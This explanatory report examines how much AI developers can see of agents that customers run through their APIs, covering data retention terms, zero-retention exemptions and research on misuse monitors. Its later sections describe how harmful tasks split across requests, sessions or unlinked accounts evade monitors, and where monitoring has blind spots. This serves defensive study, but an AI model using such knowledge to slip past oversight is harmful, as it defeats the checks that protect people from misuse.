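# What AI Developers Can and Cannot See of Agents Run by Their API Customers

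## What a model developer sees when a customer runs an agent

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that train large AI models sell access to those models through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to the model over the internet and receives text in return. Many customers use this access to build agents, in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

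An agent usually runs on someone else's computers, not those of the company that trained its model (the developer, from here on). The developer handles the text that goes into and out of the model, and has to infer what else the agent does. It is still an obvious party to watch for misuse, because it can refuse a request or close an account.

### From developer to end user

The simplest chain has three parties. The developer sells access to an API customer, an organisation that calls the model from its own software and decides what that software does. The customer's product serves an end user, who may be a person or another program. Every request carries an API key, a secret string that the developer can use to identify which account to bill, but which reveals very little about the end user.

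Customers often reach a model through a cloud company, and whether the developer handles their data then depends on the arrangement. On Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud division AWS resells models from several developers, the developer does not receive customers' prompts or the model's outputs. If AWS stores that content, it stays inside AWS, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* likewise names the cloud company as the data processor on Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic processes the data on its own API, on a separate product called Claude Platform on AWS, and in Microsoft Foundry. Since October 2026, it has also run a version of its API that customers reach through Google Cloud, as Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record. Anthropic may therefore process the data of one customer of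 a cloud company but not that of another, even if both call the same model.

Other intermediaries sit on the customer's side. Gateways such as the one described in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* pass requests from many software teams to several developers' models. Anthropic's API has an "application" profile for individuals who use a customer's product and a "passthrough" profile for companies to which the customer resells access. Stolen keys and unauthorised relays can add more parties to the chain without any registration.

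### One insurance claim, forty calls

In a hypothetical case, a software firm sells a claims-handling product to insurers. A clerk at one insurer opens a claim for a roof damaged by hail, and the firm's agent works through it in 40 calls to a model. The firm buys access to the model directly from the developer, so it is the API customer. The clerk is the end user. The harness, the software around the model that operates the agent's tools and stores its memory, runs on the firm's servers.

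Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop, in which "the model never runs anything on its own." The harness sends a request containing the conversation and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured message that names a tool and supplies the arguments, such as a policy number to look up. The harness runs the tool, then sends a new request with the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's output. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

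| Call | What the developer's servers receive | What stays out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the clerk's message and the claim | The clerk's identity, unless the text gives it away; the code behind each tool |
| 2 | Everything in call 1, the model's request for the policy record, and the record | The rest of the insurer's database |
| 14 | The earlier text plus one new line: "hail damage, repair about $6,200" | The photographs, which the harness sent to another company's image model, and that model's instructions |
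| 32 | The earlier text, the model's request for a $6,200 payment, and the reply "payment queued" | Whether money moved, whether a supervisor approved it, whether the payment system was a test copy |
| 40 | The earlier text; the model then writes a letter to the policyholder | Whether anyone sent the letter, and what came of it |

The developer therefore sees each action as a request from its own model, followed by the customer's account of the result. When Anthropic studied tool use on its public API, it could not determine whether the financial trades its model ordered ever took place, and it believed that many apparent thefts of data were really security tests. An agent that looks fully autonomous from the API may also have a person checking its work at a later stage.

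The conversation history doesn't have to be genuine either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells customers that earlier turns need not come from Claude and that they may insert "synthetic assistant messages". Customers may do this for harmless reasons, such as showing the model an example of the style they want. Anthropic's release notes say that, with its newest models, the API rejects a request that returns a block of the model's own reasoning if the customer has edited the instructions, the tools or a message from before that block. The check applies only to requests that return these blocks, so it falls well short of authenticating everything the customer reports.

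Tools that the developer runs itself are the exception. Anthropic runs web searches, page fetches and some code on its own machines, so it knows what ran and what came back. It does not know this for tools that customers define and run, which it says account for the vast majority of tool traffic.

### Why a late call carries so much

Many model APIs keep no memory between calls. Anthropic calls its main API stateless, meaning the customer sends the full conversation each time. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way, though it also offers stored conversations so that customers don't have to resend earlier messages.

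In the hail claim, request 40 and the model's reply to it contain the whole session as the model processed it. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the first request contains 5,000 tokens and every completed step adds 1,500. Request number *n* then contains 5,000 + 1,500(*n* − 1) tokens, so the last one contains 63,500. The 40 requests together contain 1.37 million tokens because each one repeats the earlier text, including the opening instructions, which the developer receives 40 times.

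This helps a developer that wants to catch misuse. An automatic check on a late request can in principle examine the policy record, the repair estimate and the payment order together, without the developer having to store the 39 earlier requests. This works only if the customer keeps including all the earlier material in each request.

### How the session comes apart

The most innocent cause of a break is a history that has grown too long. The context window limits how many tokens a model can handle in one request. Several of Anthropic's current models accept a million tokens, so the hail claim fits easily. At the same rate of growth, an agent would reach the limit after roughly 660 calls. Customers often shorten histories long before that to save money and time. They can delete old tool results, or use compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. If the claims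 firm compacted after call 25, request 40 would contain the full text of only the later steps and a summary of the early work, which might reduce the policy record to half a sentence.

The firm could instead divide the work among subagents, with a lead agent handing the policy check, the weather check and the repair estimate to three helpers, each with its own fresh history. A helper receives a narrow instruction, makes ten calls and returns a paragraph. Its tool results never enter the lead agent's history, so no single request contains all 40 steps. The developer sees what look like four conversations under one API key, mixed in with the firm's other traffic from that minute, which for a claims company might involve several hundred other roof claims.

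New sessions have a similar effect over time. An agent can write notes to a memory store, which is on the customer's side with Anthropic's memory tool. When the clerk reopens the claim a week later, the first request may contain a three-line note instead of the earlier conversation. The firm might also have switched to another API key or a second account by then. If it has switched to a different developer's model, the first developer has no further requests to examine.

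A developer receives all the text an agent sends to its models, but has trouble telling which requests belong together. In an unbroken loop, each request begins with the text of the previous one, so software could in principle match them. However, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to link independent API requests into sessions. It instead analysed each tool call separately, with its surrounding context, and accepted that it could not reconstruct longer sequences of behaviour.

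Some newer features let the developer link requests from the same conversation as a side effect. OpenAI's stored conversations have durable identifiers. Anthropic's message threads, in beta since November 2026, keep the conversation on the server so that each later request contains only what is new. A request in a thread reveals less by itself, but the developer's servers briefly hold the rest of the conversation and can match the request to it. Both features are optional, and a customer who didn't want its requests linked would presumably not use them.

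### Four layers of sight

Text can reach a developer's servers without anyone at the company learning its contents. The developer's visibility can be divided into four layers: account data, real-time classifiers, stored logs that software processes, and human review.

Account data is the least informative layer. OpenAI uses the term "system data" for account details, billing, usage statistics and other information that contains no customer content. For the hail claim, this layer would show 40 requests from one key, with inputs that grow in steady steps. An analyst could guess from this pattern that an agent was running, but not that its task involved roofs.

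Customers can add to this layer by labelling their end users. OpenAI recommends but does not require a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user. It asks customers to create the code by hashing the user's email address or user name, which scrambles it with a one-way calculation. Anthropic also makes user IDs optional. In October 2026 it launched user profiles, in which a platform can record details such as an end customer's country and a hash of their email address. Anthropic's *User Profiles* states that the company does not verify these details. The labels are useful mainly because they let a developer cut off one offender without affecting the customer's other users, but they do not tell the developer who the offender is.

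Real-time classifiers automatically check the content of a request or response and score it as it passes, without needing a stored copy. Anthropic uses Claude models as classifiers, prompted or specially trained to spot particular kinds of violation, and can run several at once. They can trigger a change in how the model responds during a conversation. OpenAI may hold back a response while it runs further checks, and it warns and eventually blocks organisations that repeatedly cross its risk thresholds.

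A classifier judges only the text it is given, but stored logs allow cross-request monitoring, in which software compares many requests over time or between accounts. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for API use by default, and these may include prompts, responses and the classifiers' verdicts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes one attack that such logs can catch, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation might look like a clumsy question, but a few hundred from one source are unlikely to be innocent.

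Human review covers far less text than any automatic layer. Anthropic says none of its staff can, by default, read retained conversations with its most capable models. A small set of approved reviewers can gain access through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. When customers use these models through Bedrock, the reviewers work for AWS, and AWS does not pass the content to Anthropic.

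### What zero data retention removes

Many businesses do not want their text stored at all, and developers offer some of them zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic defines this as not storing prompts or responses after the API returns its answer. OpenAI makes much the same promise in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Both promises have exceptions, and Anthropic does not offer ZDR for its most capable models unless it expressly agrees to. ZDR affects the four layers very differently.

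| Layer | Under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Account data | Remains, since ZDR covers prompts and responses and leaves billing and usage records alone |
| Real-time classifiers | Remain; for its specialised cybersecurity models OpenAI adds blocking of individual requests |
| Stored logs read by machines | Lose the prompts and responses, apart from stated exceptions such as content that Anthropic's automated systems have flagged |
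| Human review | Loses nearly all its material; OpenAI staff see no content except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse |

OpenAI gives two accounts of how its classifiers work for ZDR customers. It says that its existing ZDR-compatible safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. It also says, in *Cybersecurity checks*, that a ZDR customer can lose access once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, either for one safety identifier or for the whole organisation. Both can be true if OpenAI judges each request separately and keeps a count of the verdicts after the text is gone. That would catch someone who repeatedly sends requests that each look bad on their own.

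The classifier and tally would not catch an offender whose requests each look fine. If someone at an insurer used the claims agent to pay claims for invented storms, each claim could have a plausible policy and estimate and a modest payment. The classifier would pass them all and the tally would stay at zero. A program that could compare the text of 300 claims might find the same damaged roof in nine towns, but under ZDR the developer has no text left to compare. The insurer and the software firm may well have the text and would be better placed to spot the fraud in any case, but that helps little if one of them is behind it.

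### When the developer runs the harness too

Developers also sell their own agents and can see more of what those agents do. Anthropic can link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and follow a piece of work from start to finish. It can measure how long the agent ran before it stopped, and see when and why users interrupted it. It cannot reliably do any of this for customers' agents on the public API.

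A developer can also see more when it hosts the agent. A customer of Claude Managed Agents uses a ready-made harness on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Anthropic keeps the transcript of each session until the customer deletes it. If the claims firm switched to this service, Anthropic would have its 40 calls in one place, in order, with every tool result the harness had received. Anthropic would still not know whether the insurer's bank had paid. Neither this service nor OpenAI's hosted agents interface is eligible for ZDR, because both must store the state of the work to function.

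Even when Anthropic owns the agent software, however, it may not have a stored record of what the agent did. A business can run Claude Code with its own API key under a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, and Anthropic then keeps no prompts or responses beyond the usual exceptions. Claude Code is also a single product whose users overwhelmingly write software. The public API serves thousands of customers in medicine, finance and many other fields, and Anthropic has had to study actions in that more varied traffic one by one.

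## What retention and privacy terms let developers keep

A developer can look for a pattern in last month's requests only if it still has them. The standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allow some storage of prompts and responses, but for different periods. A customer's contract, its choice of model and features, and the company it buys through can each change how much of this text the developer has.

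### Ordinary API traffic

By default, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. For the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a retention period of 55 days. On Google Cloud, which also offers Gemini to businesses, Google logs prompts to most of its models only after an automated check detects suspicious activity, according to *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

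| Service | Ordinary prompts and responses | Who may read them | What the company may keep longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | OpenAI names no roles, but rules out human review under some special terms | Whatever the law requires, or OpenAI reasonably needs to protect its services or other people |
| Anthropic API, most models | Up to 30 days | Anthropic spells this out only for its most capable models: a small set of approved reviewers | Flagged text for up to 2 years and its classifier scores for up to 7; data sent with feedback for 5 |
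| Gemini API | 55 days | Authorised Google employees, once a system has flagged the text | Google gives no longer period |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, most models | No routine abuse log | Authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days |

The commonly cited figures match these documents. Axoflow's *Same model, three sets of rules*, a software vendor's guide to the terms, gives retention periods of 30 days for OpenAI and Anthropic, and two and seven years for flagged material at Anthropic. The seven years apply only to scores from chats that a classifier has flagged as violations. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep chats for more than two years if the law requires it or if it needs them to combat violations. OpenAI sets no maximum for its exceptions.

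Anthropic's documents also differ on how long it keeps text by default. In its API documentation, Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default, except with its most capable models, but it also calls 30-day retention "standard" and refers readers to its commercial policy for the ordinary rule. Since 30 days is an upper limit, both statements could be true if Anthropic deletes much of the text sooner. A customer without a special agreement should assume that its text may exist for 30 days, but Anthropic may not always have a full month of traffic to search.

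The length of the retention period matters most for slow misuse. Suppose the fraudster in the insurance example files one claim a week for an invented storm. A 30-day log would hold four or five of these claims at a time, and a 55-day log seven or eight. Anthropic's two-year period wouldn't help, because it applies only to flagged text, and the classifier wouldn't flag claims that each look ordinary.

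Developers also store text that a feature needs to work. OpenAI calls this application state. Its Responses API stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and it keeps stored conversations until the customer deletes them. This text can outlast the abuse log by years.

### How customers get an exemption

OpenAI offers two exemptions from its abuse logs to customers who apply through its sales team, get approval and accept additional requirements. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and responses out of the abuse logs but leaves every storage feature working. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps them out of the logs, and it forces off the setting that stores responses. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, a conversation could stay on OpenAI's servers for months at the customer's request while the abuse logs contained none of it.

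An approved customer can apply either control to its whole organisation or to individual projects, and it can turn both off for a particular project. OpenAI may therefore have a month of searchable requests from one team and nothing from another team in the same organisation. The customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies.

Anthropic also grants ZDR through its sales team, and enables it separately for each organisation under an account. Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and the two-year retention period still applies to text they flag.

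OpenAI's ZDR has no equivalent exception for flagged text, but OpenAI can withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a particular customer on particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Under this arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may store and read whatever its classifiers flag. It promises to notify the customer in writing before withdrawing these terms, which prevents a silent change but also gives a dishonest customer time to move elsewhere.

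OpenAI's standing exception to all customers' retention terms is for suspected child sexual abuse images. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and if the classifier detects possible abuse material, it keeps the image for manual review. OpenAI says the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind. The exception does not cover the rest of the agent's session.

Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention have to deal with each kind of storage separately, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers on the online terms are subject to the 90-day log of flagged prompts, while those who have signed a Master Agreement are exempt by default. Customers may also need to turn off caching, which stores processed text for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, and set the Interactions API not to store conversations.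 Google's Deep Research agent keeps its session data for seven days, and customers can delete the data earlier but cannot disable the storage.

### Why agents often fall outside the exemption

ZDR covers a request only if the features it uses can work without storage. At OpenAI, it covers the basic text interfaces, live audio and embeddings (numerical representations of text that software uses for search), but not stored conversations, uploaded files, batch jobs or fine-tuning. A customer with ZDR can still use the excluded features, but OpenAI may then store the data they need.

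Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It keeps data from batch jobs for 29 days and from its code-execution containers for up to 30, and it keeps uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Its API does not stop ZDR customers from using these features, because Anthropic treats using them as a choice to exempt that data from the agreement. An engineer at the claims firm could move overnight work to the batch interface to save money and create a 29-day record without any warning from the API. By contrast, customers who have enabled Anthropic's safeguards for US health data get an error message if they try most ineligible features.

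The features that remain eligible for ZDR at Anthropic include its tools for running commands, editing files, operating a computer and storing an agent's memory, all of which the customer runs on its own machines. Claude Managed Agents also qualifies if the customer hosts it and stores the transcripts itself. The web search and page-fetching tools qualify in their basic form even though Anthropic runs them. Still, a business that wants to stay within ZDR generally has good reason to run its agent's tools and memory itself, where the developer can see least of what they do.

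Many agents reach outside tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. If the claims agent queries a weather company's MCP server about hail at a certain address, the weather company receives the address and keeps it under its own policy. OpenAI warns customers about this, and its ZDR promise covers only its own copy. Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from ZDR, so it may also store the exchange under its standard policy.

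Neither developer can delete the weather company's copy. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when Anthropic's tool fetches an ordinary web page for an agent, because the publisher may record the page's address and details of the request.

### When a cloud company holds the logs

On Amazon Bedrock, a customer's settings determine what a developer can see. AWS lets customers choose a retention mode and blocks requests to any model that needs more retention than the customer allows. In the "none" mode, AWS writes no prompts or responses to durable storage and shares nothing with the developer.

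The most permissive mode is called "provider_data_share". In June 2026, AWS used this mode to share prompts and responses with Anthropic for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with a retention period of up to 30 days. By October, AWS had labelled the mode "legacy" and no longer shared content with any developer.

A retention mode sets the most data retention a customer permits, and each model has its own minimum. For example, the claims firm might use both Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 can run without retention, but Fable 5 belongs to a more capable class of models, and Anthropic has required retention for that class since June 2026.

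| The firm's setting | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| "none", October 2026 | Works; AWS keeps nothing | AWS refuses the request |
| "provider_data_share", June 2026 | Works; AWS may keep the text, and Anthropic receives none | Works; AWS shares the text with Anthropic, for retention of up to 30 days |
| "provider_data_share", October 2026 | Works; AWS keeps nothing | Works; AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and may review it, and Anthropic receives none |

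On AWS, a project's setting overrides the account's, which overrides the model's default. The firm could therefore leave its account on "none" and open one project for Fable 5 in the newer "aws_review" mode, which has the same effect as the October version of "provider_data_share". If an administrator forbade every mode except "none" across the company, nobody there could call Fable 5 through Bedrock unless Anthropic had approved the account for ZDR.

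Google Cloud applies stricter logging to outside models that it designates "Advanced AI". It stores all prompts and responses for these models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer scan them for abuse with automated tools. The designation covers every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It also covers several families of OpenAI models, which Google Cloud added in private preview in October 2026, as Pogorelec reported in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). A project is exempt from this logging only if the model's developer offers ZDR for that model and approves the project.

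Google and Anthropic give different accounts of where the Claude logs go. Google Cloud tells customers they must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Google's instruction names only the models released in June, so it may be left over from an arrangement like the one AWS dropped. In either case, the customer's own encryption keys do not protect Google's abuse logs.

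In Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic handles Claude's data itself, a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) needs a separate Azure subscription for the Claude models that require retention. For OpenAI's models, Microsoft runs its own abuse monitoring. Axoflow reports that Microsoft can store flagged prompts and responses for up to 30 days and that authorised employees may review them. Microsoft offers customers with highly sensitive data its own version of modified abuse monitoring, which removes the human review for those it approves.

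These arrangements can split a single customer's record. If the claims firm sent half its Opus requests directly to Anthropic on standard terms and half through Bedrock, Anthropic would have at most 30 days of the first half and none of the second.

### How much traffic leaves no stored text

The terms from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google state what each company may keep, but not how much of its traffic falls under each rule. They don't give the share of requests, tokens or customers under zero data retention (ZDR), the number of flagged sessions, or the number of conversations that reviewers open. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether stored logs cover nearly all of a developer's business traffic or only the less sensitive part.

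The closest published numbers are about demand. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes working with more than 100 customers on a way to monitor their use without holding their data. Anthropic spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest US companies, and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Many of the businesses it worked with found it hard to use models that required retention. These organisations are very large and could account for a lot of traffic, but a company that took part didn't necessarily have zero data retention, or use it for everything.

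OpenAI's rules on storage location may put more customers outside its ordinary abuse logs. Customers who want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States must be approved for its abuse-monitoring controls. In most regions that means ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, but in Europe OpenAI also accepts two arrangements that keep some content for safety purposes. A Japanese or Canadian company that wants its data stored in its own country may therefore be left out of the ordinary logs, even if it did not object to them.

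### Cyber models and the price of privacy

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted security professionals access to models with fewer restrictions. A tester who writes code to exploit a flaw may send much the same prompts as an attacker, so a developer needs another reason to trust the request. Both companies check who the customer is and have tied access to whether they can monitor what the customer does.

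OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for verified defenders, and released the more permissive GPT-5.4-Cyber. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it warned that access might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention (ZDR). It was particularly concerned about customers on third-party platforms, where it may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

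That warning did not exclude ZDR customers from the programme. In June, OpenAI told applicants that approval did not include ZDR, which they would need to discuss with the company separately. The programme later became part of Daybreak, a scheme with a higher tier, Daybreak Red, for advanced work. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, API projects that use ZDR generally also need Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's newer system for automated checks across requests. ZDR customers can therefore join, but usually only if they accept more monitoring than ordinary ZDR involves.

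Anthropic started with a stricter rule and has since loosened it. In April 2026, *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its Cyber Verification Program, said that organisations on ZDR were not currently eligible. By July, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that API customers on ZDR could get access by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on, while keeping ZDR elsewhere. The programme was not yet available through Bedrock or Google's cloud.

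The rules changed again in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still requires data retention from participants, but it makes an exception for organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models, which can use the programme with ZDR for internal work. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the ZDR option for Fable as a temporary arrangement for eligible customers, which Anthropic can withdraw. The exception shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept other grounds for trust instead of stored text, at least for organisations it has vetted.

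Access through Bedrock is still limited to organisations with such an exemption. Anthropic says this is because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. AWS, however, says its own staff may review Fable 5 content. The two statements are consistent only if Anthropic means something more specific, perhaps review by its own staff or a process for following up individual flags.

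Google Cloud's rules show the same trade within a single model. Ordinary use of recent Claude Opus models there is exempt from the "Advanced AI" logging. If a customer turns on the setting for Anthropic's cyber programme, Google logs every prompt and response, and Anthropic requires the customer to turn on data sharing with Anthropic too. Google treats its own Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) similarly and may keep prompts and responses for up to 30 days. For customers with a Master Agreement, Google calls this "ZDR-aligned" because the logs sit in the customer's environment and Google's staff do not review them. Google's use of "ZDR" is looser than Anthropic's and OpenAI's because a copy is still stored.

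The developers are most cautious when their customers' own customers use the model. OpenAI's trusted access does not extend to outside users. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm can use its programme on behalf of clients. A firm can also apply to build a defensive product on these models, but it must keep data retention on and prevent its customers from directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

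## Experiments on harm that no single request shows

One reason developers give for storing prompts is that some misuse shows up only when software or staff compare many requests. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's service in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A request for Claude to click a button on a website looks the same whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

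A running tally for each account can catch someone whose requests are each slightly suspicious, but not frauds like the invented hail claims, where every request looks ordinary.

### How suspicion adds up

Suppose the odds that an account is malicious start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious account is twice as likely as an honest one to send a given suspicious request. By Bayes' rule, each such request doubles the odds. After fourteen requests, the odds are 16,384 to 10,000, a probability of about 62%. If the same person splits the fourteen requests evenly between two accounts that the developer can't link, the odds for each account are 128 to 10,000, a probability of about 1.3%, and few developers would close an account on that basis.

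The doubling assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that once we know whether an account is malicious, its earlier requests don't help us predict the next one. Real requests often break this assumption. An honest security tester's script might send fourteen near-copies of one prompt. If the first doubles the odds that the account is malicious and each later copy raises them by a fifth, the probability ends up at about 0.2%. Dependence can also make the evidence stronger, because two requests that are harmless separately may be strong evidence of malice together.

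The calculation also leaves out the requests that don't look suspicious. Suppose 2% of a malicious account's requests look suspicious, compared with 1% of an honest account's. Each request that doesn't look suspicious lowers the odds that the account is malicious by about 1%. Fourteen suspicious requests out of 20 still give a probability of about 61%. Fourteen out of 1,400 give only about 1 in 790,000, well below the starting probability, because a large customer will produce many suspicious requests by chance.

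Linking accounts can also make honest users look suspicious. If a developer mistakenly links two honest accounts with seven suspicious requests each, its suspicion rises from 1.3% for each account to 62% for the pair.

### Monitors that read a whole conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of agents. In 582 of them, a user divides a harmful task into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. The researchers compared these with 583 similar but harmless transcripts and allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless ones.

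A monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the divided tasks, so most of them contained at least one message that gave them away. A monitor that read the whole conversation so far caught 96%. Two versions of a monitor that Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues designed for divided tasks in 2025 caught 94% and 95%.

The monitors' timing was much worse. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the end of the task. It did in only 17% of the harmful transcripts for the monitor that read everything, and in 50% for the best monitor. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during harmless preparation. Monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent went on to refuse. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts in which the agent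 refused at the first harmful step.

Using the conversation history can also reduce false alarms. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it scored each user message alone, and 22% when it scored the accumulated messages. The share of harmful conversations it missed fell from 6.3% to 4.2%.

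These results give little reason to store logs, because the latest request in an unbroken session already contains the history. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of hateful stories built up over several image requests, recommends that providers keep users' inputs in order and judge their combined meaning. Stored logs matter more when the evidence is spread over separate sessions.

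### Monitors that remember an account

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a monitor that keeps a record of a user's earlier requests. They took biology and cybersecurity questions that well-guarded models refuse, divided them into smaller questions, and tested how well monitors could distinguish these from parts of permitted questions on the same subjects. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

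Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on the separate parts, and training it on similar examples raised this to 0.76. The researchers then kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, from histories of 10 to 400, and had a model judge them together. With a larger model, Llama 3 70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended heavily on how well the model could reason about what it read. The method needed only a short stored record and one extra model call, but a large volume of harmless requests could still considerably increase its false alarms.

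Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable identity, but an API key usually identifies a business. Unless the claims firm in the earlier example had labelled its users, a record of the 30 most suspicious requests on its key might contain requests from 30 different clerks.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three ways of reading an agent's work over many sessions. The test had 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them all. For a harder version, another model reworded sessions that had looked suspicious on their own.

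| What Claude read | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| The full log of all sessions | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| A selection of up to 50 high-ranking messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

When given the full log, Claude caught five of the twelve reworded attacks that it had missed when reading session by session, but it missed six that it had caught before. The logs fitted easily into the model's context window, so Azarafrooz attributes these misses to the volume of harmless material around the evidence. When given the ranked selection, Claude caught six of the twelve and raised the fewest false alarms.

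With so few scenarios and only one family of models, small differences mean little. The ranked selection also had its own prompt. Even so, the result counts against the idea that a developer can solve the problem just by storing more. A small record might be enough if software can choose well what goes into it. But the software has to choose before the pattern is complete, so it may leave out a message that looks ordinary at that point.

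### Monitors that compare accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested attacks that spread harmful work over several accounts. Their agents completed hacking exercises while each account's conversation looked like ordinary engineering. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught these attacks about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

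The researchers then built a monitor that works in four steps:

1. A model gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Software converts the request to an embedding and places it in a cluster with similar requests from all users.
3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. If the request scores high, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from separate sessions, a model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse.

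Few requests reach the last step, so the extra delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor, which links conversations, caught 81% to 87% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The single-conversation monitor caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. At a hundred to one, the new monitor caught 66% and the single-conversation monitor 55%, both with false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, even if others had already succeeded.

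With a false-alarm rate of 1.47%, most of a monitor's alarms would be wrong on a large service where malicious conversations are rare. A service that handles 4 million requests a day, in conversations of 40 requests each like the hail claim, has 100,000 conversations a day. If one in 10,000 is malicious, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 1,470 conversations. Even if it caught all ten malicious ones, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right. At ten minutes per case, reviewers would need about 245 hours to review one day's false alarms. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

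Two checks with independent 1% false-positive rates would reach that level if both had to agree. But honest security testing that sets off one check will probably set off the other, so the combined rate would be higher than 0.01%.

### When honest users act together

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a monitor that looked for accounts whose topics shifted together. Khilar used real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and treated each scrambled internet address as an account. Khilar then added groups of accounts that were collecting a model's answers to train another model. The final test, run after the design was frozen, used 17 weeks of data that had not informed the design.

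The detectors caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time had caught almost none of these campaigns during development, which makes this stronger evidence for comparing accounts than the hacking exercises provide.

But honest accounts also send related requests. Many students work on the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. When Khilar had small groups of harmless accounts work through a standard mathematics test, one detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks during development. It had learned to detect coordinated changes of topic, which honest customers also produce.

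Khilar also shows mathematically why better software can't always fix this. Suppose a harmless group appears in a fraction π of weeks and its requests have exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign's. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α can detect the campaign with a probability of at most α/π. If such groups appear in 10% of weeks and the developer tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor has at most a 10% chance of detecting the campaign. Relays, which Khilar did not simulate, may be the hardest case because they pass on real users' requests and could match ordinary traffic closely.

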